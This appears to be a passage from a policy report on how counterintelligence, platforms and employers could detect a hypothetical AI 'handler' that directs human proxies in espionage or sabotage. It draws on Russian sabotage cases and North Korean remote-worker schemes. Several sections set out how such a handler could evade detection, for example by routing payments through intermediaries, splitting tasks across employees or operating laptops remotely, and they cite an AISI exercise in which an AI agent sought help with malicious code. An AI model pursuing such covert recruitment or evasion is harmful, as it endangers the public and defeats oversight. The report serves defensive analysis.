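If an AI handler pays through a gig platform, the platform can look up the card or account that funded one suspicious job and list every other job it funded. This puts the platform in roughly the same position as the investigator who found the broker's wallet. The platform's task is easier than tracing cryptocurrency because it also has the job descriptions, and its list contains one client's workers instead of all a broker's customers. As with linked accounts, though, the platform first needs a reason to investigate a job.

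A handler can use a third party to avoid paying workers directly. According to RUSI, investigators of Russian sabotage have found payments routed through lawyers, intermediaries' ordinary bank accounts, and European acquaintances living in Russia. An AI handler could similarly have a person pay its workers. Tracing the payments would then lead to that person, who might be as unwitting as the workers. That would still help investigators, because an intermediary who has paid ten people can name all ten and show the messages containing the payment instructions.

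The payer can also be whoever runs the AI handler, as in the TaskRabbit test. Tracing the payment would then lead to the operator but wouldn't show that software had chosen the worker and the price.

Financial methods cannot detect unpaid help, such as the help the AI agent in AISI's exercise sought from the software maintainer. Payment in kind, however, can leave records. The car in the IKEA case presumably had a previous owner and a registration history, although no bank would have reported the transfer.

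### Who checks whose identity

Banks, exchanges and platforms check identities to protect themselves from fraud and comply with money laundering laws. These checks usually cover their own customers, so what investigators can learn about the payer depends on how the money travelled.

| Payment route | Usual check on the payer | Usual check on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | By the payer's bank | By the worker's bank |
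| Gig platform, funded by card | By the card issuer; the platform may check little more than whether the card works | By the platform or its payment company, and by the worker's bank |
| Licensed cryptocurrency exchange | By the exchange, if the payer has an account there | By the exchange where the worker cashes out |
| Private wallet to an informal cash desk | Often none | Often none |

Gig platforms tend to check workers' identities more than clients'. They pay workers and may send them into strangers' homes, so they have good reasons to establish who the workers are. A client mainly has to be able to pay. In the TaskRabbit test, the worker saw only the client's false name.

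Some Telegram recruiters demand a copy of the recruit's passport. This identity check gives the handler leverage over the recruit, who learns nothing reliable about the handler in return.

Requiring platforms to verify clients as carefully as they verify workers would give investigators a name to start from, though not always the right one. Investigators in the 2023 money mule operation reported that criminals were using AI to create fake identities and get past the checks for opening accounts online. A genuine identity can also mislead investigators if an AI agent is spending from a stolen account, or from one whose owner no longer checks what the agent buys.

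## Looking for meetings, travel and the task itself

An AI handler can pay for a task under a false name, but a person still has to carry it out, for example by going to a naval base and photographing the gate. Counterintelligence services have long used physical surveillance to catch people during such tasks. They usually start by following the handler to a meeting. When the handler is software, they must start with the proxy's journey or the place where the task happens.

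### Following an officer to a meeting

A counterintelligence service watching a suspected intelligence officer first learns his routine, such as when he leaves the embassy and which way he drives home. A team follows him when he departs from that routine. If he sits down with a stranger, or passes one closely enough to hand something over, some of the team follow the stranger instead. The service can then look up the stranger's employer, calls and travel, and decide whether to make an arrest or wait for another meeting.

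A dead drop is harder to observe because the officer and the proxy visit the hiding place at different times. Investigators who see the officer leave something behind have to watch the spot until someone collects it, which could take days.

One observed exchange can end an operation. Mulligan writes that the officer will be expelled at best, and the proxy will at least go to prison. Embassy officers apparently still take the risk. In January 2026, Germany's federal prosecutors ordered the arrest of a German-Ukrainian woman in Berlin. They accuse her of gathering information for a Russian intelligence officer at the embassy and helping him make contacts, according to Die Zeit's *Russlands Spione im Visier der Bundesanwaltschaft* (2026).

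Poland has given such officers fewer places to work. It decided to close the Russian consulates in Poznań, Kraków and Gdańsk, one after another, between November 2024 and November 2025. Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW, says that its own vigilance and greater public awareness have pushed Russian intelligence stations towards Russian-speaking and pro-Russian circles. The closures presumably leave surveillance teams with fewer officers to follow.

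### Cheaper surveillance and its limit

Good surveillance of a trained officer has always taken several teams, their vehicles and a lot of waiting, and only the most capable services could sustain it regularly. Mulligan argues that technology, including AI, is making it cheaper and more effective. Cameras in transport hubs and outside a suspected officer's home and office record his movements and help the service model his behaviour. Small drones could follow him around the clock and cover every exit of a building he enters.

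Stored footage also makes dead drops easier to investigate. Mulligan quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who points out that cameras can record both the officer's winding route to the hiding place and the proxy who turns up a week later. Nearly everything in such recordings is innocent, and until now people had to search them by hand, but AI can pick out the few encounters worth a closer look. Mulligan thinks software could also notice odd movements, such as an officer setting down a paper cup too carefully because it hides a memory card.

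If the movement looks natural, his paper-cup argument still applies, and the service has to suspect the person before it examines the cup. Suppose it suspects 40 officers in a city of a million, where everyone passes 100 other people at close range each day. Software would have to assess 4,000 encounters a day involving the officers, compared with 50 million if the service had no list of suspects.

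Mulligan is advising CIA officers on what to prepare for, and he makes few claims about what services already do. He gives no figures for how often software would recognise a handover or how many innocent passers-by it would flag. But one of his lessons, that officers' cover will become more important, depends only on services being unable to investigate everyone.

An AI handler has no home or office to monitor by camera, and it doesn't travel to dead drops. Even a perfect camera network would record only the proxy, who would be one of the million.

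### What the proxy still has to do

A proxy who takes orders from software may still have to travel, take pictures, deliver things, buy materials or find a helper. A recent German case shows how much investigators can learn from these actions.

On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near Ukrainian cargo planes at Leipzig/Halle airport. It had apparently failed to explode because its detonation system was faulty. *Гибридная война против Германии* (2026), a summary of German press coverage by the Latvian news site bb.lv, reports that forensic specialists found biological traces on the drone, inside the explosives container and on an antenna near the airport, and that these matched entries in European databases.

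By early September, German media were reporting on two suspects. One is a Belarusian citizen who entered the Schengen area on an Italian tourist visa. The other, whom investigators consider a possible organiser and instructor, apparently flew into Berlin, drove a hire car to Saxony and left Germany two days before the attempt.

Investigators could collect all this evidence without knowing about a handler, so most of it would also exist if an AI system had given the orders. They may have been lucky that the equipment survived. They started late, after one suspect had gone home. Germany blames Russia, which denies involvement.

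The case also suggests that an AI handler would need human help with a complicated attack. Software can send written instructions, which are enough for a task like photographing a gate. But if the attackers need someone to train them or bring equipment, that person has to travel and leaves records too.

The materials used in an attack can also provide leads. In September police found several homemade explosive and incendiary devices on power lines near the Jänschwalde power station in eastern Germany. Only one had gone off, and investigators can try to trace the parts of an intact device to a shop or an online order.

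### Accomplices and travellers in the sabotage cases

The fullest public data on how remotely directed proxies behave come from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in The Hague, and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. They keep a list of attacks and plots in Europe that they confidently attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026.

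About 95 percent of these perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Roughly 90 percent acted with at least one other person, although the press often calls such people disposable agents and imagines them working alone. Around half lived outside the country they targeted, travelled there for the operation and left immediately afterwards.

A plot in Lithuania combined both patterns. In September 2024 a Spaniard and a dual Spanish-Colombian citizen tried to burn equipment at a company that makes military goods for Ukraine. A Russian and a Belarusian then travelled from Spain to try again, but also failed. A Cuban came to assess the damage, and a Colombian based in Spain acted as intermediary. An investigator who identified any one of the six could search that person's travel bookings and phone for links to the others.

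These links would be valuable against an AI handler. An accomplice can describe the proxy, and tickets and border checks show where the proxy has been. But the links may not lead to anyone above the proxy. According to Die Zeit, Germany's chief federal prosecutor, Jens Rommel, says Russia relies mainly on cheap, untrained helpers who could reveal hardly anything about its intelligence structures if caught.

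The 90 percent figure probably exaggerates how often investigators will find a group, because it counts people rather than incidents. The data include 11 Serbians arrested in September 2025 over a series of provocations, such as leaving pig heads outside mosques in and around Paris. If ten people each set one fire alone and a group of 11 set another, 52 percent of the arsonists would have accomplices, but 91 percent of the fires would have a single arsonist. Groups may also be easier to catch, because any member can expose the others.

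The travel figure could be too low, because someone who leaves the country the same day may never enter the data, or too high, because crossing borders creates records that make people easier to identify. Both figures also come from plots that often involved arson or explosives, whereas a delivery driver can photograph a gate on his usual route without special travel or an accomplice.

ICCT's update added 41 incidents, 29 of which the researchers identified retrospectively. Twenty of the 29 dated from 2024, eight from early 2025 and one from 2023. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends, and the services may have known about some of them from the start, so these dates do not show how long services need to detect a plot.

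Arrest dates are a better guide where they exist. In Latvia, a group allegedly burned the property of a company involved in a defence project in autumn 2023, prepared to burn a truck in early 2024, and filmed further targets for its Russian organisers. Police detained three of the four suspects in spring 2025, about a year and a half after the fire, when the fourth was already in prison for an unrelated crime. Authorities have stopped other plots before they were carried out. In October 2025, for example, Polish and Romanian authorities stopped a plan to send incendiary parcels through a Ukrainian courier company and burn down the company's building in Bucharest.

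The Associated Press has also tracked more than 150 incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*. The similar total is weak confirmation, because the AP's count relies on links made by Western officials and both lists miss whatever governments keep secret. The German government told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that it could not disclose its findings on disposable agents even in a classified document.

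### What the German and Polish figures count

Germany's numbers are much larger because they include suspected cases. ICCT cites 320 suspected sabotage attempts recorded in 2025 and says the perpetrators are rarely identified, but it attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. The German figures come from leaked or published analyses by the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), and they conflict.

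| What the BKA counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sabotage, as reported in February 2026 | 2025 | 321 |
| Suspected sabotage, as reported in September 2026 | 2025 | 191 |
| Suspected sabotage | January to August 2026 | 165 |
| Sabotage of transport facilities | 2025 | 93 |
| Acting as an agent for the purpose of sabotage | 2025 | 12 |

Swissinfo's *Alemania registró en 2025 un total de 321 casos sospechosos de sabotaje* (2026) reports 321 suspected sabotage cases in Germany in 2025, while bb.lv, citing the newspaper BILD, gives 191 and warns that the counting criteria have changed. Hromadske's *Germany records 165 suspected sabotage cases and more than 1,000 suspicious drones* (2026) reports 165 cases for the first eight months of 2026, a rate of about 250 a year. That would be a fall from 321 or a rise from 191, so the figures can't establish whether sabotage is increasing.

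They also don't show how many of the people responsible were proxies. UNN's *In Germany, 165 suspected acts of sabotage have been investigated* (2026) reports that the BKA defines sabotage as the deliberate disruption of economic, military, political and similar processes. This definition doesn't require a foreign principal, but the offence of acting as an agent for sabotage requires an order from a foreign power. According to wallstreet-online's *Bundeskriminalamt meldet mehr Sabotage gegen Verkehrswege*, that offence first appeared in the BKA's transport figures in 2025, with 12 entries.

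Many attacks have domestic causes. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the interior ministry attributes 425 of 445 attacks on the electricity network since 2019 to left-wing perpetrators, according to osna.fm's *Germany Faces Surging Critical‑Infrastructure Sabotage, Majority Linked to Ultra‑Left Militants*. An investigator there who assumed that a foreign handler was behind a damaged power line would usually have been wrong.

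Poland's ABW opened 6 espionage investigations in 2022, 13 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The 69 opened in 2024 and 2025 match the total for 1991 to 2023. Poland therefore opened about 50 from 1991 to 2021, or fewer than two a year.

ABW presents this growth as evidence of both a greater threat and its own effectiveness, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone how much each contributed. The agency re-established ten field offices in July 2024 and received more money, so it could probably have found more cases even if the threat had stayed the same. It also handles most of its operations outside court, through measures such as expulsions and entry bans.

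Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ABW's cases have produced 91 suspects, 62 of whom have been detained. That is about one suspect for each of the 88 investigations opened from 2022 to 2025. ABW's *Komunikat dotyczący działalności dywersyjnej FR* (2024) describes a single reconnaissance and sabotage network, uncovered in 2023, in which courts had already convicted 16 people. If the totals include that network, many of the other investigations must have no named suspect.

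The agency's May 2026 report also says that Russian services have changed who carries out the work. In 2023 they relied mainly on one-off recruits found online. During 2024 and 2025 they put more emphasis on organised cells drawn from criminal networks, preferred former soldiers, militiamen and Wagner mercenaries, and trained more people inside Russia.

ABW gives no figures for this shift. ICCT found that 44 of its 172 perpetrators had criminal records, but that total combines all four years, so it can't show a trend. If ABW is right, the change could help investigators, because established criminals may already have police files and trainees have to travel to Russia. But it would make public job adverts less useful for finding the most serious plots. An AI handler that hired strangers online would look more like the Russian recruitment of 2023, a method that ABW says has become less important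 but hasn't ended.

### Starting from the target

If investigators know neither the handler nor the proxy, they can watch the places a hostile principal might want to attack. A camera at a base's gate records everyone who stops there, whoever sent them. In one of ICCT's French cases, surveillance cameras filmed a man putting pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe. He then reported back to the head of an association that investigators suspect of collecting information for Russia.

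Guards and cameras are most useful if they detect reconnaissance, because it may precede an attack. An information note for German companies from the Bavarian employers' associations bayme vbm (2025) says that the scouting seen so far is probably meant to gather information about security arrangements, and tells companies to expect arson and other damage. The BKA recorded 112 offences linked to suspected espionage in the first eight months of 2026. More than 60 involved unauthorised photographs or film of military sites or weapons. In another 26, investigators suspected preparation for sabotage.

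Noticing someone doesn't always lead to identifying them. On 9 August a guard at a gas processing plant in Lower Saxony went to look for the people flying drones nearby and met two men in balaclavas. They slammed his head against a car and fled, and police could not find them, according to *More than 165 alleged sabotage incidents have been recorded in Germany* (2026). Police rarely catch the operators of suspicious drones, although the BKA counted 747 incidents involving such drones in those eight months.

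The first sign is often damage or a break-in. *Fast jeden Tag ein Fall von Sabotage* (Bewarder, Diehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a forced door at an electrical substation in Wuppertal, where police later found a bag of tools. The police ruled out attempted theft and opened a sabotage investigation against unknown suspects. The tools might carry fingerprints or DNA, but the break-in itself doesn't show whether the intruders were working for anyone.

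Regular inspections can find sabotage before it does harm. According to a paper from the Bundestag, a routine check in January 2025 found several kilograms of foreign material in the propulsion system of the *Emden*, a German warship under construction. Hamburg's police and prosecutors presumed sabotage. Euronews (2026) reports that prosecutors in Oldenburg dropped the investigation in another naval case because nobody could determine whether the damage was deliberate, wear and tear, or a material defect. Unless investigators can establish that someone caused the damage, they have no proxy to look for.

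Small tasks pose a similar problem. Poland arrested two Ukrainians and three Belarusians accused of photographing critical infrastructure, hanging posters and painting graffiti for Russian intelligence. ICCT reports that they allegedly did this from March 2024 to February 2025 in Rzeszów, Warsaw, Łódź and elsewhere. A local police officer who saw a single poster or piece of graffiti would probably have treated it as petty vandalism.

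Repeated incidents could reveal a connection if they pass through one organisation. *Brandgefährlich* (Erb, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that parcel bombs in DHL aircraft nearly caused a disaster. A courier company can compare the senders and contents of suspicious parcels, so it might see that several were connected without knowing who organised the plot.

Germany is trying to make such comparisons nationwide. Since October 2025 the BKA has collected suspected cases of sabotage and espionage centrally, and federal and state officials have met every Wednesday in Cologne to compare them. A bill the Bundestag adopted in January 2026 would require operators of critical infrastructure to report security incidents or face fines, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German police records hundreds of sabotage acts against critical infrastructure including energy* (2026). This should help with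 forced doors and damaged cables, but it will help less with errands that nobody recognises as incidents.

There are also too many possible targets to watch them all closely. ABW reports that Russian plots in Poland targeted large shops and other public places as well as military sites. A naval base has guards and cameras, but a hardware store or courier depot has little reason to record who photographs its entrance.

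At the base, three delivery drivers who photograph the gate on different days might each appear on camera for a few seconds. Security staff would see three people with ordinary reasons to be there. If the base kept the footage and the platform could search its jobs by location, investigators could match the visits to the accounts that had ordered the photographs. But someone at the base or the platform would still have to notice a visit or a job and report it.

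## Monitoring employees and remote workers

A naval base keeps detailed records on the people who work inside, but has almost no information about the drivers who pass its gate. If a hidden handler is directing an employee, some of the evidence may already be on the employer's servers.

### From a log entry to a decision

An insider-threat program combines several kinds of records. Access logs list logins, opened files and badge swipes. They can show that an engineer opened the plans of a fuel depot at 9 p.m., but not why. User activity monitoring covers what people do on their work devices, such as installing a program, plugging in a removable drive or uploading a file, and some systems also capture the screen. It doesn't normally cover employees' personal phones.

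Personnel records list an employee's job, salary, leave dates, past complaints and any outside work they have declared. They help an analyst interpret the logs. For example, a 9 p.m. login is more significant if the engineer is supposed to be on holiday.

Continuous vetting mostly applies to people with security clearances. American agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. They now rely on automated checks that search criminal, financial and other records year-round and can pick up an arrest or a large unpaid debt soon after it happens.

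Software turns the records into alerts either by applying a fixed rule, such as flagging anyone who copies more than 500 files to a removable drive in a day, or by learning each person's habits and flagging deviations from them. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project or a changed shift. If there isn't one, the analyst usually takes the case to colleagues in security, human resources and the legal department, who can question the employee, restrict their access or call in a counterintelligence service.

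A person can also start a review without any alert from software. In a 2025 decision, DOHA, the Pentagon office that hears disputes over security clearances, described a contractor's security officer who learned that an employee had travelled abroad without reporting it. The breach was minor, but she decided to check his clearance and found that six other federal contractors held it too. His manager had not known that he was working for anyone else.

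### Tests on an imaginary company

Employers rarely publish logs of what their staff do, so researchers usually test automated detection on the CERT insider-threat datasets from Carnegie Mellon University. These simulate a company's records, including logins, emails, file access, web visits and use of removable drives. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours, plugs in a removable drive and uploads files to WikiLeaks.

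Two versions, r4.2 and r5.2, appear in many studies. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives their sizes.

| | CERT r4.2 | CERT r5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded actions | 32,770,222 | 79,856,664 |
| Employees with abnormal actions | 70 | 99 |
| Abnormal actions | 7,316 | 10,306 |

Only about one action in 4,500 is abnormal in the smaller version of the dataset, and one in 7,700 in the larger. This makes it hard to train software to recognise insiders. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) had 146,721 normal sequences from r5.2 to train on, but only 84 that contained insider activity. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) avoids this shortage by training its model only on normal behaviour, so that anything unfamiliar stands out. This approach has a weakness, because much innocent behaviour is also unfamiliar.

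*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) shows the trade-off between catching insiders and raising false alarms most clearly. It compared several detectors on r4.2. One that relied on rules and thresholds raised 79.72 false alarms a day. Another, which required supporting evidence from behaviour, emails and the order of events, raised 6.32 a day, which would still give an analyst about 30 in a five-day week.

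A third detector used a general-purpose language model to convert the logs into numbers. It raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but found almost none of the insiders. Its F1 score for identifying insiders was 0.031. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most of the insiders and most of the people it flags are insiders. The evidence-based detector scored about 22 times higher, or roughly 0.68.

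Language models can also read logs directly. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 381 ordinary logs and four that showed an insider threat. Both models caught all four threats. One of them, apparently GPT-4o, had a false-alarm rate slightly above 10 percent, or about 40 innocent logs, so about ten of every eleven of its alerts would have been wrong. Newer models might do better. Four threats are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, and accuracy is a misleading measure on this test because software that never raised an alert would have been 99 percent accurate.

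Such results may not carry over to a real workplace. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the CERT data, criticises the data for showing little variety of behaviour and containing no examples of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). The data also lack the chat threads, task tickets and shared documents found on a modern company's servers. The activity dates from 2010 and 2011, so none of the simulated employees uses a chatbot. Real employees also cover for sick colleagues, change teams and work strange hours before a deadline, all of which software can flag as abnormal.

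The *Hybrid* study mistakenly describes r4.2 as a "real enterprise insider-threat dataset". The data is simulated, so a real company's false-alarm rate could be much higher than the study's figures. *OrgForge-IT* offers a replacement that may be more varied, but it is also synthetic, so it can't show how often real employees would set off an alarm.

The invented insiders also do far more than many proxies would, averaging about 105 abnormal actions each in both versions of the data. An employee who opened three files for a stranger would leave three entries in the log, and those might look normal. Detection rates for the invented insiders are therefore a poor guide to how often such an employee would be caught.

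### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs at Western companies, which provides a real test of workplace monitoring. Its government takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The workers apply under stolen, false or borrowed identities. Local helpers receive the company laptops and keep them connected at home, so the work appears to be done locally. The press and American officials call such a home a laptop farm.

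These workers are people, but they pose much the same problem for an employer as a hidden AI system would. The employer deals with an identity and a laptop, while somebody it has never met does the work.

KnowBe4, an American cybersecurity firm, discovered its hidden North Korean worker almost immediately. The firm had interviewed him four times by video, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024). KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* adds that his references were very positive and his background check was clear, because his identity belonged to a real American. He began loading malware as soon as he had the company laptop. Security software on the device alerted the firm's staff, who phoned him to offer help and became more suspicious as they talked. The software would not have raised that alert if he had quietly done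 his job.

The case of Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong shows how more patient schemers can get past an employer. Vong worked in a nail salon in Maryland and had no experience in software. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) reports from court records that a man calling himself William James contacted Vong through a phone game and told him he could earn money "legally" by getting developer jobs and handing over his login details.

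In January 2023, James sent a Virginia company a false résumé in Vong's name. A senior developer there interviewed a man who said he was Vong, took a screenshot of him and recommended hiring him. In March, the real Vong held up his passport and driving licence in an online interview with the chief executive, and the company took another screenshot. It then assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that agencies use to manage sensitive defence information. The FAA authorised a government identity card for him, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. Vong installed remote-access software on the company laptop, and James did the work from Shenyang, China.

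The passport was genuine and belonged to Vong, so the identity check correctly established who he was, but it couldn't establish that he would be the one doing the job. He was exposed when the company submitted his details to DCSA for a secret clearance, which revealed that he might have another job. The chief executive showed Vong's picture to the senior developer only after the company had fired him. The developer replied that this was not the man he had interviewed or the one who had attended the daily meetings. The company had held both screenshots for months, but nobody had compared them.

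At least 12 other companies hired Vong between 2021 and 2024. The Virginia company paid him about $28,000 over roughly four months, which looks like an ordinary salary. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports from the criminal complaint that his annual income rose from about $30,000 to more than $400,000 in 2022, when he drew 15 salaries besides his pay from the spa. No single employer could see his total wages, which would have made the jump obvious. A court sentenced him to 15 months in prison in December 2025. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes James as probably North Korean.

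### How many employers the scheme got past

Other cases involved many more companies. Christina Chapman hosted laptops at her home in Arizona (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025). Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran shell companies and laptop farms from New Jersey (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). CyberScoop reports that Erick Prince's company supplied supposed IT workers to American clients. Prosecutors accuse Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena of hosting laptops and helping with fake documents starting in 2019 (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026).

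| Local helpers | US companies that hired the workers | Money the scheme brought in |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | More than $17 million |
| Wang and Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million |
| Bostelle and Pena (charged) | About 70 | More than $3 million |
| Prince and his alleged partners | 64 | Nearly $950,000 |
| Vong | At least 13 | More than $970,000 |

Chapman's figures average about $55,000 per company, which suggests that many of the workers kept their jobs for months. None of the companies in the table detected the fraud when hiring. Some may have noticed something later and quietly dismissed the worker, so it's unclear how many also failed to detect it after hiring. The official accounts of the Chapman and Wang cases don't include that number or what first led investigators to the defendants.

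Investigators can learn about many employers at once by finding the person who hosts the laptops. When they searched Chapman's home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 computers, each with a note she had attached naming the employer and the identity used. Searches may now be yielding less. The Justice Department (2026) reports that in September 2026 officers seized about 187 devices from more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, an average of fewer than five each. The FBI says North Korea now uses more farms with fewer laptops in each.

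The FBI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to identify the Texas network, according to Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. CrowdStrike was finding an average of two new cases a day that month. A firm that protects many companies can notice the same unusual equipment or login pattern at several of them, which an individual employer can't.

Some of the older signals also worked. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Dark Reading's *Tennessee Man Helped DPRK Workers Get Jobs at US Orgs, Fund WMDs* reports that Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville, received a monthly fee from a handler called Yang Di.

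### Checking who is at the keyboard

Employers have responded by checking remote applicants more carefully. The FBI suggests requiring a US passport, asking for several forms of identification or verifying the person live, and it wants employers to keep checking after hiring. It warns that no single sign identifies these workers reliably, so employers should combine weak signs. A remote-control program on a laptop may be harmless, but it is more suspicious if the employee has also changed bank accounts three times.

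The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments, lists further signs. Freelance platforms can look for several accounts that share an identity document or internet address, and for accounts that stay logged in unusually long. Employers can look for someone who refuses video calls, or whose manner changes with the time of day, a possible sign that a team shares the account.

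Hired helpers weaken many of these checks. North Korean workers now pay Americans to attend interviews, give fingerprints and take urine tests. The FBI also reports that some workers get a job and then pass the assignments to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The employer might then trace the work to a freelancer who knows nothing about North Korea. Platforms and employers that look only for North Koreans would miss this arrangement, but a live check that the person working is the person hired could still catch it.

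Strict checks also harm innocent people. The FBI describes the risk of false positives as unusually high and warns that aggressive controls could hurt legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants. Even a second job, the sign that exposed Vong, can have an ordinary explanation. In a 2026 decision, DOHA quotes a cybersecurity manager who lost both his remote jobs when his employers found out. He said he had not realised how strictly they applied their rules on outside work. An automated search for second jobs would have flagged both him and Vong.

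### An employee who takes instructions on a personal phone

Suppose an AI handler contacts an engineer at the naval base through a messaging app on her own phone. It claims to represent a marine supplier and offers her $200 for a patrol boat's maintenance schedule. The conversation and the payment bypass the base's computers, so user activity monitoring records neither.

Carrying out the handler's request can still leave records in the employer's data. If the engineer opens the schedule, the access log records her name and the time. An analyst could question the entry if she has never worked on that boat, but probably not if she services it every month. If she sends the file from her work computer, the monitoring software may record that too. If the handler instead asks for something she already remembers, or for a photograph of the gate, she creates no new entry.

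The base would have the same blind spot if an embassy officer had sent the messages. An AI handler could also split the job among ten employees, each opening one file for a different, apparently unrelated customer, so that none of them departed much from their normal habits. But an analyst can search the log by document as well as by employee. If all ten files concern the same patrol boat, this search may reveal the pattern. If a copy of one file later turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, investigators can use the log to identify everyone who opened it.

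Continuous vetting adds little here, because it might show that the engineer is deeply in debt but not that she has sold anything. The base may have to rely on the engineer or a colleague to report the approach.

### A contractor with a hidden system behind them

Suppose the base hires a remote software developer who lets a hidden AI system do his work. Like Vong, he lends out his identity, but he can attend every interview and meeting himself, so comparing screenshots would reveal nothing. Other warning signs, such as clumsy translation and changes of personality during the day, might disappear too. The joint alert already acknowledges that language models can help North Koreans write convincing profiles.

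Some technical signs would remain. If the AI operates the company laptop from outside, it still needs a remote connection, which monitoring software can detect. An account that seems to be active around the clock, or that records more hours than one person could work, would also deserve attention. If the developer sends the employer's files to another computer for the AI to work on, the transfer may appear in the network logs.

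Investigators have a harder time detecting a developer who does his own work but occasionally follows an AI handler's instruction, such as making a small change to the base's software. His identity, location, laptop and working hours are all genuine. The employer can still see the change, because programmers normally keep a history of who altered which line and when. Another programmer can review the change and ask what it is for. In AISI's hacking exercise, a maintainer refused to approve malicious code even though he didn't know an AI agent had written it.

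| Signal | North Korean worker using a hired identity | Contractor who passes work to a hidden AI | Contractor who takes direction from a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different person on camera | Sometimes | No | No |
| Remote control of the company laptop | Usually | Only if the AI operates that laptop | No |
| Employer's data leaving the company | Almost always, by the FBI's account | Likely | Depends on the task |
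| Record of changes to code and files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions from the handler | Rarely on the company's systems | Rarely on the company's systems | Rarely on the company's systems |

Even a signal that survives may not reach the employer. The FBI explains that most North Korean workers must record their screens to prove they are working, but the recording is made on the worker's own device, which can be several connections away from the company laptop. The laptop's log may therefore show no copied file even though data has left. The same could happen if an AI system read a contractor's screen remotely.

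Companies that hire through an outside supplier know even less about the worker, because they may never have seen the worker's documents or spoken to the previous employer. North Korean IT workers often get hired through contract work, according to FBI guidance from July 2025. The client still controls what the contractor can open, so limiting access to the files the job requires reduces the damage even if nobody discovers who is doing the work.

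### Why contact with an AI proves little

Searching the base's network logs for staff who use AI systems could flag most of the office, since employers often tell people to use them for emails, code and summaries. The search could still miss the engineer, who received her instructions on her own phone.

Sending confidential material to an unapproved AI service is a better reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the employee has a handler either. An employee who pastes a report into a private chatbot account to save time may leave the same network record as one who sends it to a hostile system. The employer has reason to act in both cases because the data has left its control. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer would have to read the exchange, if the monitoring software kept it, and ask the employee what the report was for.

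The text of an exchange between an employee and an AI system might show which was directing the other. In ordinary use, the employee asks for something and the software supplies it. An exchange deserves a closer look if the software asks for a restricted file, promises money, and receives the file an hour later. The request alone could be innocent, since an employer's own AI assistant may also assign tasks and ask for documents. The employer can check whether the assistant is its own and whether anyone authorised the request. If the conversation took place on a private phone, the employer usually has neither the text nor the right to demand it, and has only the record of file access to work from.

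## Getting reports from recruits and the people around them

If an engineer takes instructions on her own phone, the base's monitoring can't capture the messages. Investigators may still learn about them if she or someone she confides in reports the contact. Tips were already among the most common detection methods in Herbig's database, and they may matter more when investigators have no intelligence officer to follow.

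### From noticing something to making a report

Before investigators receive a useful tip, somebody has to notice something, realise what it might mean, be willing to speak and know whom to tell. The person who hears it then has to take it seriously.

In Ukraine's Ternopil region, officers from the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU, or SBU in Ukrainian) and the juvenile police had been visiting schools and universities to explain how Russian recruiters approach young people, and had handed out personal phone numbers. According to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), a recruiter approached a student a few days after one of these visits. She told a juvenile police officer, and her report prevented a crime and identified the handler.

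The process can also fail after someone makes a report. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames more than four years after a colleague's tip about him.

A proxy who knows what is going on has reasons to keep quiet, but a deceived one may be willing to talk to the authorities and see no need to. In Ukraine, callers claiming to be SSU officers ask elderly people to track a soldier or leave a package under his car at 5 a.m. LB.ua reports that when officers detained one military pensioner, he couldn't believe he hadn't been working for his own country. He thought the caller was from the SSU, so he had no reason to report the call.

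SSU (2026) tells the public that the agency doesn't set "tasks" or send official documents through messaging apps. People can use this fact to test a handler's claim to work for the SSU, and it would also expose an AI handler that made that claim.

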